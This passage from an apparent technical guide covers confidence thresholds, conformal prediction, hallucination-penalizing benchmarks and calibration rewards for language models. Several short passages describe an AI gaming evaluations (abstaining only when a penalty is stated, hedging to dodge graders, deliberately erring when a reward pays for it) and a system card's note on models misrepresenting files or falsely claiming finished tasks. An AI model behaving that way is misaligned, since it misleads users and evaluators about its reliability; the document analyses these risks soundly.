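Suppose a review costs 50 and an error costs 1,000. The confidence threshold for referring a case is then 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95. At a confidence of 0.97, letting the model decide has an expected cost of 30, less than a review. At 0.90, the expected cost is 100, twice that of a review. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, prove that if the score is calibrated, no other rule based on confidence alone has a lower expected cost than this threshold.

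The rule also applies to abstention when no reviewer is available. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) gives a system that queries clinical databases 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for withholding an answer. Answering scores at least as well on average as withholding when p is at least λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 19 points again gives a threshold of 0.95.

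If scores are overconfident, the rule can skip reviews that would have saved money. Suppose a team skips review for 100 cases with a stated confidence of 0.96. It expects 4 errors, which would cost 4,000, and saves the 5,000 that reviews would cost. If 15 of the answers are wrong, the errors cost 15,000, three times the cost of reviewing every case. Underconfident scores can lead the team to pay for unnecessary reviews. If answers scored at 0.90 are right 99% of the time, the team pays 50 per review to avoid an expected loss of 10.

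A team can recalibrate the scores before setting a threshold, or use cases with known answers to find the threshold with the lowest average loss directly. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares the two approaches for Laya, an open model that chooses from a list of options. With each error counted as a loss of 1, letting the model decide every case gave an average loss of 0.306 per case. Recalibrating and then setting a single threshold reduced the loss by up to 0.028 per case compared with a single threshold on the original scores. Separate thresholds for different groups of cases reduced it just as much without recalibration, but the team then has to maintain a table of thresholds.

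### When the reviewer can be wrong

Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewed case still ends in an error with probability r, a review costs R + r · E on average. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the corrected rule, under which the model decides when

p > 1 − r − R/E

With the same costs as before, a reviewer who is wrong 3% of the time lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.92, and one who is wrong 10% of the time lowers it to 0.85. Here r is the reviewer's error rate on the cases the model would refer, which are often hard for people too. If the reviewer is wrong on 25% of those cases, the threshold falls to 0.70. Few teams will know this rate without measuring it. Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers accept a wrong output and how often they change a correct one.

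Errors can also differ in cost. A model that wrongly reports that no filing deadline applies may cost a client 1,000, while a false alarm about a deadline costs 200. If a review costs 50 and the reviewer is always right, the model needs a confidence of at least 0.95 to report "no deadline" without review, but only 0.75 to report "deadline". *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a team with time for only k reviews should spend them on the k cases with the largest expected saving, which for a perfect reviewer is (1 − p) · E − R. Reviewing a case at 0.97 confidence where an error costs 10,000 saves an expected 250, so it comes before a case at 0.90 where an error costs 1,000 and a review saves 50.

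### The curve of selective risk against coverage

Costs are often hard to put into numbers, so a team can instead try every threshold on cases with known answers and plot selective risk (the error rate among the cases the model decides) against coverage (the share of cases it decides). The table shows both measures for 1,000 invented cases, along with the total cost if each error costs 1,000 and each review costs 50.

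| Threshold | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 30% | 3 | 1.0% | 38,000 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 10 | 2.0% | 35,000 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 26 | 3.7% | 41,000 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 51 | 6.0% | 58,500 |
| None | 100% | 110 | 11.0% | 110,000 |

Each row is a point on the curve. A team that tolerates a selective risk of up to 2% takes the row with the highest coverage within that limit, which is the threshold of 0.95. A team with staff to review 300 cases needs a coverage of at least 70% and has to accept a selective risk of 3.7%. A team that knows its costs takes the row with the lowest cost, which is also 0.95, as the cost rule predicts. The rule caps the error probability of each case that the model decides at 5%, but the selective risk is only 2% because most of those cases are well above the threshold.

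Lonkar points out that selective risk does not always fall as the threshold rises. If the 300 most confident answers had contained 12 errors instead of 3, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 would have increased the risk from 3.8% to 4.0%. This could happen if the model repeats certain mistakes with full confidence. A team therefore has to measure the curve on its own cases.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. Estienne and colleagues object that this area, like AUROC, depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so it does not show whether the cost rule will work.

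### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer at a minimum rate that the team chooses. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, reviewed 106 studies that apply it to language models. The most common version is *split conformal prediction*. Here is an example with a calibration set of nine multiple-choice questions and a target of 80%:

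1. For each calibration question, take the probability that the model gave the correct option and subtract it from 1. Suppose the nine results, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. A high value means that the model found the correct answer unlikely.
2. Compute the rank ⌈(n + 1) × 0.8⌉, where n is the number of calibration questions and the brackets mean rounding up. With nine questions the rank is 8, and the eighth-lowest value is 0.70.
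3. For a new question, keep every option whose value is at most 0.70, meaning every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives A 0.50, B 0.35, C 0.10 and D 0.05, the set is {A, B}.

If the new question comes from the same source as the nine others, its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls among the lowest eight is 8/10, or 80%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated, though poor probabilities make the sets larger or less informative.

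If the set contains exactly one answer, a team can let the model decide the case, and otherwise refer it. Researchers have tested this approach on court cases (see the section on law). The team should also refer the case if the set is empty, which happens here when no option reaches 0.30. According to Ashby and colleagues, methods that score answers without token probabilities, for example by agreement among samples, tended to produce smaller sets, with set coverage closer to the target.

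The guarantee is an average over both the new cases and the possible calibration sets. For a particular calibration set of nine questions, the true coverage of the prediction sets typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points. More calibration cases narrow this spread and make higher targets possible. A 95% target needs at least 19, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of cases and the prediction set has to include every option. The guarantee fails when new cases stop resembling the calibration set, which a later section covers.

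A coverage guarantee that holds on average over cases may not hold for one patient or client, or for a subgroup. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions, and their prediction sets contain the right answer 92% of the time. If the other 100 have rare conditions and their sets contain it only 72% of the time, overall coverage is still exactly 90%. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, note that an exact guarantee for every kind of case is impossible without strong assumptions about the data. A team can calibrate separately for each important group, but each group then needs enough cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports weaker guarantees where groups have few cases.

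A 90% target also does not mean that single-answer sets are right 90% of the time. Suppose 60 of 100 sets contain only one answer, and 10 of the 100 omit the right answer. If all 10 are single-answer sets, the model is wrong in about 17% of the 60 cases it decides.

### Bounding the error rate among decided cases

*Risk control* bounds that error rate directly. In the *Learn then Test* method, the team fixes a list of candidate thresholds and a limit, say a selective risk of 5%. It starts with the highest threshold that leaves enough cases for a test and works down. At each threshold, it counts the errors among the decided calibration cases and calculates the probability of that few errors or fewer if the true rate were 5%. The threshold passes if this probability is at most 5%. The team stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. With at least 95% probability over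 the choice of calibration set, the selective risk at that threshold is within the limit.

In the table above, the thresholds 0.98 and 0.95 pass easily. At 0.90 the model made 26 errors in 700 decisions, or 3.7%. This threshold fails because a model with a true error rate of 5% would do that well about 7% of the time. The team therefore ends up with 50% coverage, although the observed error rate at 70% coverage was below the limit.

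Skipping the test is risky because a team that takes the lowest threshold with an observed error rate under 5% will tend to get a true rate close to 5%. About half the time, that rate will be over the limit by chance. Brom and Weigang compared the two approaches in 190 evaluations, most of them on short user requests, with thousands of random calibration sets in each. The untested threshold failed to provide the promised error control in 147 evaluations, and Learn then Test failed in none. On newly collected items, however, Learn then Test also failed in some cases.

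Other methods bound the error rate only on average over calibration sets. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one of them, LEC, as less conservative than methods based on upper confidence bounds, so the model can decide more cases, but a team has less assurance about the one calibration set it has. Neither approach can make a weak model accurate, and if no threshold passes, the model decides no cases.

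### How many cases a guarantee takes

A model that makes no errors in n independent cases may still have a positive error rate. If the true rate is η, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − η)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below η, that chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − η)

For an error rate under 5%, this gives 59 cases without a single error, and for one under 1% it gives 299. Lonkar's example of 0.1% takes 2,995. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n. Any error raises the requirement:

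| Error rate to certify | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The required cases are ones that the model decides, so at a coverage of 50% the team has to label about twice as many to find enough of them. A hospital that wants a separate guarantee for each of ten departments needs ten times that number. Related cases count for less than independent ones, so Lonkar warns against treating pages of one bank statement as independent. The same applies to several notes about one patient.

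*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a model called Jev, which compares pairs of answers and passes the uncertain ones to GPT-6, with a target of losing no more than two percentage points of accuracy. When the threshold was set on 48 labelled calibration pairs without a safety margin, it missed the target in 39.7% of 2,000 random draws. With a margin, increasing the number of pairs from 96 to 384 cut the median share of cases passed on from 32% to 13%, and the target was missed less often. Fewer referrals can therefore make up for the extra work of labelling.

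Whether a team can certify a threshold also depends on how it uses its labels. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), one procedure could not certify a threshold in any of 20 random splits of the data. A second procedure chose a threshold on one part of the data and tested only that threshold on another part. It certified the threshold in 12 of the 20 splits.

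### Dropping doubtful claims from long answers

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain a serious error, so accepting or rejecting it whole wastes information. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a system that removes doubtful claims instead. The system has GPT-4 split an answer into claims and write five more answers to the same question. It scores each claim by how many of the five contain it, drops the claims that score below a threshold, and merges the rest into a new text.

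Split conformal prediction sets the threshold. For each calibration answer, people mark the false claims, and the software finds the lowest threshold that removes all of them. If an answer has claims scored 5, 4, 3 and 1 and only the one scored 3 is false, the threshold has to be just above 3, which also removes the true claim scored 1. The software then picks the threshold at the same rank as before, which is the eighth-lowest for nine answers and a target of 80%. On average over new cases, at least 80% of the filtered answers will contain no false claim.

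Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 annotated answers for each of three tasks. For short biographies, removing around half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%. For questions typed into Google's search engine, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics solutions, removing only about 10% raised it by a similar amount. With so few calibration answers, the result varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

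Later studies found that the method removed much more content. Cherian and colleagues applied it to medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo with a target of 90%, and it kept only 24% of the claims on average. A better combination of scores raised this to 39%. They also found the guarantee less reliable for biographies of obscure people than for those of famous ones. They propose letting the guaranteed probability vary between answers. The system aims to keep at least 70% of each answer and states the probability that what remains is free of false claims, usually between 50% and 85%. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. The system discloses the lower probability, but it is unclear whether a patient can use an answer with a 63% chance of being free of errors.

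A more basic problem is that an empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how much this can distort the results. They filtered answers that two models had written from retrieved documents, with 60 questions from each of three datasets. At a target of 95%, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the filtered answers had no unsupported claim, so the guarantee held. The table shows what was left:

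| Model | Questions | Claims kept | Answers not empty | Fully supported, among those not empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 5.2% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 14.9% | 31.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 8.4% | 22.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 28.2% | 51.4% | 93.8% |

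For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 64.6% to 9.7%. The share of non-empty answers that were fully supported rose only from 70.3% to 71.7%, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from deleting whole answers. The small calibration sets explain part of this. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% target requires rank 30 of 30, so the single worst answer sets the threshold for all the others. The score is probably another cause, because it measures how similar a claim is to the retrieved text, and a false claim on the right topic can be very similar.

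In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about empty answers and propose better measures, including the share of answers that are not empty, the share of those without a false claim, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. They also replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. When the calibration set contained a matching share of false claims, the filter met its target again, but many more answers came out empty. A compact model that checks whether a reference text supports a claim scored claims as well as large language models did, using less than a hundredth of the computation, which is encouraging for small teams.

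Filtering can also make an answer worse by removing a true claim. If the filter keeps "take 1,000 mg" and removes "wait at least four hours before the next dose", every remaining claim may be correct, but the advice is more dangerous. In a chain of reasoning, the filter can keep a conclusion and remove the step that supports it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by judging claims together with the steps they depend on, whereas the original method judges each claim separately.

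## How to evaluate a model under development without rewarding guesses

A team developing a model tests many versions on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and keeps the ones that score best, so the scoring rule influences what the released model does when it is unsure. Most benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, and count "I don't know" as wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring models on accuracy is one reason they still state falsehoods with confidence. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an earlier presentation of the argument, gives the example of a question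 about someone's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none.

SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models show how accuracy can reward guessing. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it made 3.7 times as many errors. If each right answer earns one point and each error deducts L points, the scores are 16.0 − 20.8L for GPT-5-mini and 20.6 − 76.8L for o4-mini. o4-mini scores higher only when L is below about 0.08, so it is the better choice only for someone willing to accept about 12 extra errors for each extra right answer.

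Kalai and colleagues also checked ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Only WildBench, which has a language model grade replies to real user requests, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. On its ten-point scale, a reply that admits uncertainty could still score 3 or 4, lower than a fair reply with factual errors, which would score 5 or 6.

All this shows what the scores reward, but it is less certain how much of the guessing in released models comes from selecting models by accuracy. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA.

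### Facts that appear once in the training text

Pretraining already pushes a model towards guessing, before anyone runs a benchmark. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on a pretrained model's error rate under simplified conditions:

- Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of equally plausible ones, and no pattern connects the answers to different questions. Birthdays come close to this.
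- Each answer has a single fixed wording.
- The training text contains no errors, though it may contain abstentions, and its questions come from the same source as those the model faces later.

The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

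where K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much of the distribution the sample had missed. If 20% of the examples concern people whose birthday appears once, then about 20% of new questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared. The model can't know those dates. It could abstain, but a model that imitates its training text will give a date wherever the text would. A model that always abstained on unfamiliar people would have a large δ, and the formula would no longer imply that it makes any errors.

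With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the lower limit on the error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With one million examples, it is about 0.08. Kalai and colleagues' summary, that a model gets at least 20% of such birthdays wrong, therefore holds only with a lot of data and a small δ.

They describe a small δ as a form of calibration. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from how often pieces of text occur, whereas confidence scores are calibrated when they match the model's accuracy. An assistant that abstains when it is unsure can have a large δ even if its confidence scores are well calibrated.

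The result gives a minimum error rate but does not explain every error. Country capitals appear so often in training text that the minimum for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. The minimum applies only to pretrained models. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but a developer who then selects versions by accuracy works against that training.

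### Stating the penalty in the question

A benchmark can stop rewarding guesses by subtracting L points for each error and giving 0 for an abstention. By the decision rule in the previous section, answering then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answer only above | Expected score of an answer with confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
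| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

Penalizing errors is an old idea that some school exams use. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. With a closed rubric, the question doesn't show whether the tester wants a best guess or only safe answers. With an open rubric and a penalty of 1, the tester adds a sentence to explain that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain when its confidence is below 50%. If the penalty is 0, the tester adds a request for a best guess instead.

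The tester can also give partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 0.75, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they considered it easier to understand.

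Open rubrics let evaluators distinguish caution from ignorance. GPT-5-mini, for example, had looked less knowledgeable than o4-mini only because it was more cautious. When the question told it to guess, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its error rate also rose, to 76.7%.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces errors. They ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. The error-reducing method has three steps:

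1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model compares the two answers.
3. If they are consistent, the system returns the first one. Otherwise it abstains.

The table shows results without the method, then with it. The error rates are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, closed rubric | Wrong, closed rubric | Score, open rubric, L = 0 | Score, open rubric, L = 1 |
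|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a closed rubric, the method removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. The comparison at a penalty of 0 slightly favors the method, because the system can't abstain there and the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. That is a different method, but a system can switch to it only if it knows the rubric.

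A hidden penalty would also have favoured the method. With a closed rubric and a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14. So the penalty matters more than its disclosure for getting a developer to adopt the method. Disclosure matters when comparing models that differ in caution. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, abstained on about a third of the questions by default, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when asked to guess.

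At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the two-answer method, so a program that always abstains would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, and at 9 it means fewer than 90%. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. The two-answer method raised their scores at both penalties. Like other consistency checks, it misses errors that a model repeats.

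The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table does not rank the four models, which newer ones have since replaced. The closed-rubric baselines also depend on the setup. In OpenAI's own SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini answered noticeably more often than in Kalai and colleagues' run, with 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% abstentions.

### What developers and testers report

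Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers rarely publish calibration results. Some developers now publish separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, usually in the *system card*, the report on a model's tests that accompanies its release. Readers can use these counts to apply their own penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on questions in 12 languages, taken from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of those languages. The model got 32.7% right and 12.1% wrong, and replied "Unsure" to the other 55.2%. Abstention counts can't establish calibration, although the summary describes this result as well calibrated. The model was right on about 73% of the questions it answered. It would score better than a model that never answers if the penalty were 1, but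 slightly worse if the penalty were 3.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual questions that models answer without access to the web. Its main index is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. The company also publishes accuracy and a non-hallucination rate, which looks only at the questions a model did not get right:

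non-hallucination rate = abstentions / (abstentions + wrong answers)

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, that model came first on the index and on accuracy but 15th on the non-hallucination rate. A model that gets 75% of questions right, gets 20% wrong and abstains on 5% has an index of 55, but its hallucination rate is 80%, because it gave wrong answers to 80% of the questions it didn't get right. A more cautious model that gets 45% right, gets 2% wrong and abstains on 53% has a lower index of 43 but a hallucination rate of under 4%.

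The results from November 2026 show a similar split. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the current version of the benchmark and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2%, among models that got at least 45% of the questions right (Voss, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, 2026). If this is the benchmark's usual rate, which excludes the questions a model got right, Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most about 2.3% of all questions wrongly.

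Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate tests of hallucination change much, because developers compete on the main scores. One main score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now includes such a test. Its October 2026 version gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 10% wrongly, and abstains on 30%, an extra guess raises the combined score only if it has a better than 65% chance of being right. If the model answers 30% wrongly and abstains on 10%, the guess needs a chance of about 95%. This part of the index therefore discourages guessing quite strongly. The other 85% covers coding, science, office work and exam questions, and has no separate component for abstention.

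Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports both accuracy and a calibration error, which is based on the confidence a model states with each answer. For instance, a model that gets 10% right and always states 85% confidence has a calibration error of 75%. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed the benchmark in mid-2025, every model had an accuracy below 30% and most had a calibration error above 70%.

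Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error does not measure hallucination. If a model always states 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all its answers are wrong and as high as possible when they are all right. They are right, but abstention counts don't measure how confident a model is in the answers it does give. A team that will show confidence scores to users, or set thresholds on them, needs both calibration error and abstention counts.

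### More answers or fewer errors: Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with different safeguards, describes such a trade-off. Anthropic ran the Mythos version on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error, and above those of all other Claude models.

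If the net score hardly changes while both counts rise, the number of right answers must have risen by about as much as the number of wrong ones. In effect, the new model replaced abstentions with answers that were right about half the time. At a penalty of 1, this is neither a gain nor a loss. Two invented models, one cautious with 70% right and 12% wrong and one bolder with 77% right and 20% wrong, show how much the verdict depends on the penalty:

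| Penalty L | Cautious model | Bolder model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 77 |
| 1 | 58 | 57 |
| 3 | 34 | 17 |
| 9 | −38 | −103 |

A developer who reports only accuracy would present the model that guesses more as an improvement. A clinic or law firm that uses answers without checking them would be better off with the model that guesses less. At a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, it should use neither model without a further filter.

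Anthropic discloses the change in the summary of its card, so customers can take it into account. The card also shows that factual recall is only one kind of reliability. In Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour, the new model misrepresented files and earlier messages less often than previous models did, and it less often claimed to have finished a task when it had not. Anthropic replaced the model with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In an exercise with teams of scientists, Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 overrated small variations on existing work, a fault that a test of short factual questions would not reveal. In the new card, Anthropic therefore calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

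### Objections

A model that never answers makes no errors, so it gets a perfect non-hallucination rate. Evaluators usually guard against this by publishing that rate together with accuracy, or by comparing only models above a minimum accuracy, as in the ranking that Gemini 4 Carbon led. Scores that penalize wrong answers also prevent the problem, because a model that always abstains gets 0.

A model could also game the evaluation in a subtler way that is harder to rule out, by learning to abstain when it sees a stated penalty but still guessing in ordinary use, where people almost never state one. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use. A developer can check for this gaming by running the same questions with and without the rubric and comparing the error rates. Developers also need a rule for grading replies like "I would guess 1942", which fit none of the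 three categories well. If the grader counts these replies as abstentions when they are wrong and as answers when they are right, a model can avoid the penalty for wrong guesses by hedging.

People may also dislike a model that keeps declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues did not test how users react, but GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions on SimpleQA, and a product that declined that often would probably lose many users. The rate for everyday questions should be much lower, because SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, such as the years in which a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president. A model can also search the web or ask what the user meant. When neither helps, as with a birthday that isn't public, the model must still choose between guessing and abstaining. It could show its guess with a low confidence score, but Kalai and colleagues point out that some people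 ignore such warnings.

The strongest objection is that no single penalty suits everyone. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong answer about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous, especially if the number is too high. Anthropic's net score and the AA-Omniscience index apply the same penalty of 1 to all of these errors. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but give no numbers.

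Testing at several penalties answers most of this objection. A developer can run each version of a model at stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 and once without a rubric, and publish the three counts for every run. A hospital can then look at the results for a penalty of 9, and someone choosing a brainstorming tool can look at those for 0. Developers can also use the same penalties in training rewards, which the next section covers. The method still treats all errors within a run as equally serious, so it can't distinguish between the two mistakes about the lift.

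High penalties also make scores less precise, because a few errors can change them a lot. Suppose a model answers 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 5% wrong and abstains on 35%. At a penalty of 1, its score is 0.55, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. At a penalty of 9, the same answers give a score of 0.15 with a margin of about 0.13, so the developer cannot tell this model from one that scores 0.05. Matching the precision of the first score would take about 13 times as many questions.

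## How to train a model to state calibrated confidence

The scoring rule matters even more in training than in evaluation, because training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a right answer usually gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of the confidence the model states. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.3 whether the model states a confidence of 0.3 or 1.

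### How rewarding correctness leads to overconfidence

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of responses to each question, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average. GRPO then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average ones less likely. For example, if the reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and 2 of 8 responses are right, the average is 0.25. The right responses are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below.

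The software adjusts the tokens that state a response's confidence along with the rest. Suppose both right responses state 0.9, while three of the wrong ones state 0.9 and three state 0.6. The adjustments for 0.9 add up to 2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and those for 0.6 add up to −0.75. Training therefore makes 0.9 more common, although only two of the five responses that state it are right.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B during RLVR on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of the ECE that counts only overconfident groups of answers rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

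Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that RLVR must produce overconfidence, but it does not establish this. Contrary to their claim, the best possible model need not put all its probability on a single right response, because any mix of right responses earns the same reward. A model that is always right would also deserve full confidence. They argue more plausibly that a model that has become certain on its training questions may stay certain on similar new questions that it gets wrong.

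In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to make the answers uncertain. The version trained with RLVR never stated a confidence during training, so the researchers asked for one after each test answer. It got 63.0% of the HotpotQA test questions right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same three values.

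Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improved calibration on HotpotQA, the dataset used for training. Before training, the model answered 39.7% of questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53. Training then raised its accuracy closer to its stated confidence. On six unfamiliar test sets, accuracy stayed at about 54% and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model's uniformly high confidence looked well calibrated on one of the six, a set of common-sense questions, because they were easy enough that it got about 90% right.

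### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues add a penalty for miscalibration to the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong and states a confidence q. The outcome y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not:

reward = y − (q − y)²

The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

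| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

Honesty earns the most. For any probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [(p − q)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (p − q)²

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, where an honest model earns p². A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated, but it earns 0, which is less than p² for any answer with a chance of being right. Answers that are more likely to be right also earn more. With honest reporting, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

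### When a deliberate error pays

A developer who cares a lot about calibration might give the squared gap more weight. With a weight of k, honest reporting earns

p − k · p(1 − p)

At k = 2 and p = 0.3, the expected reward is 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. The model would do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose with confidence 0, which earns 0. This is true whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for k = 2. At k = 1, a deliberate error is never better.

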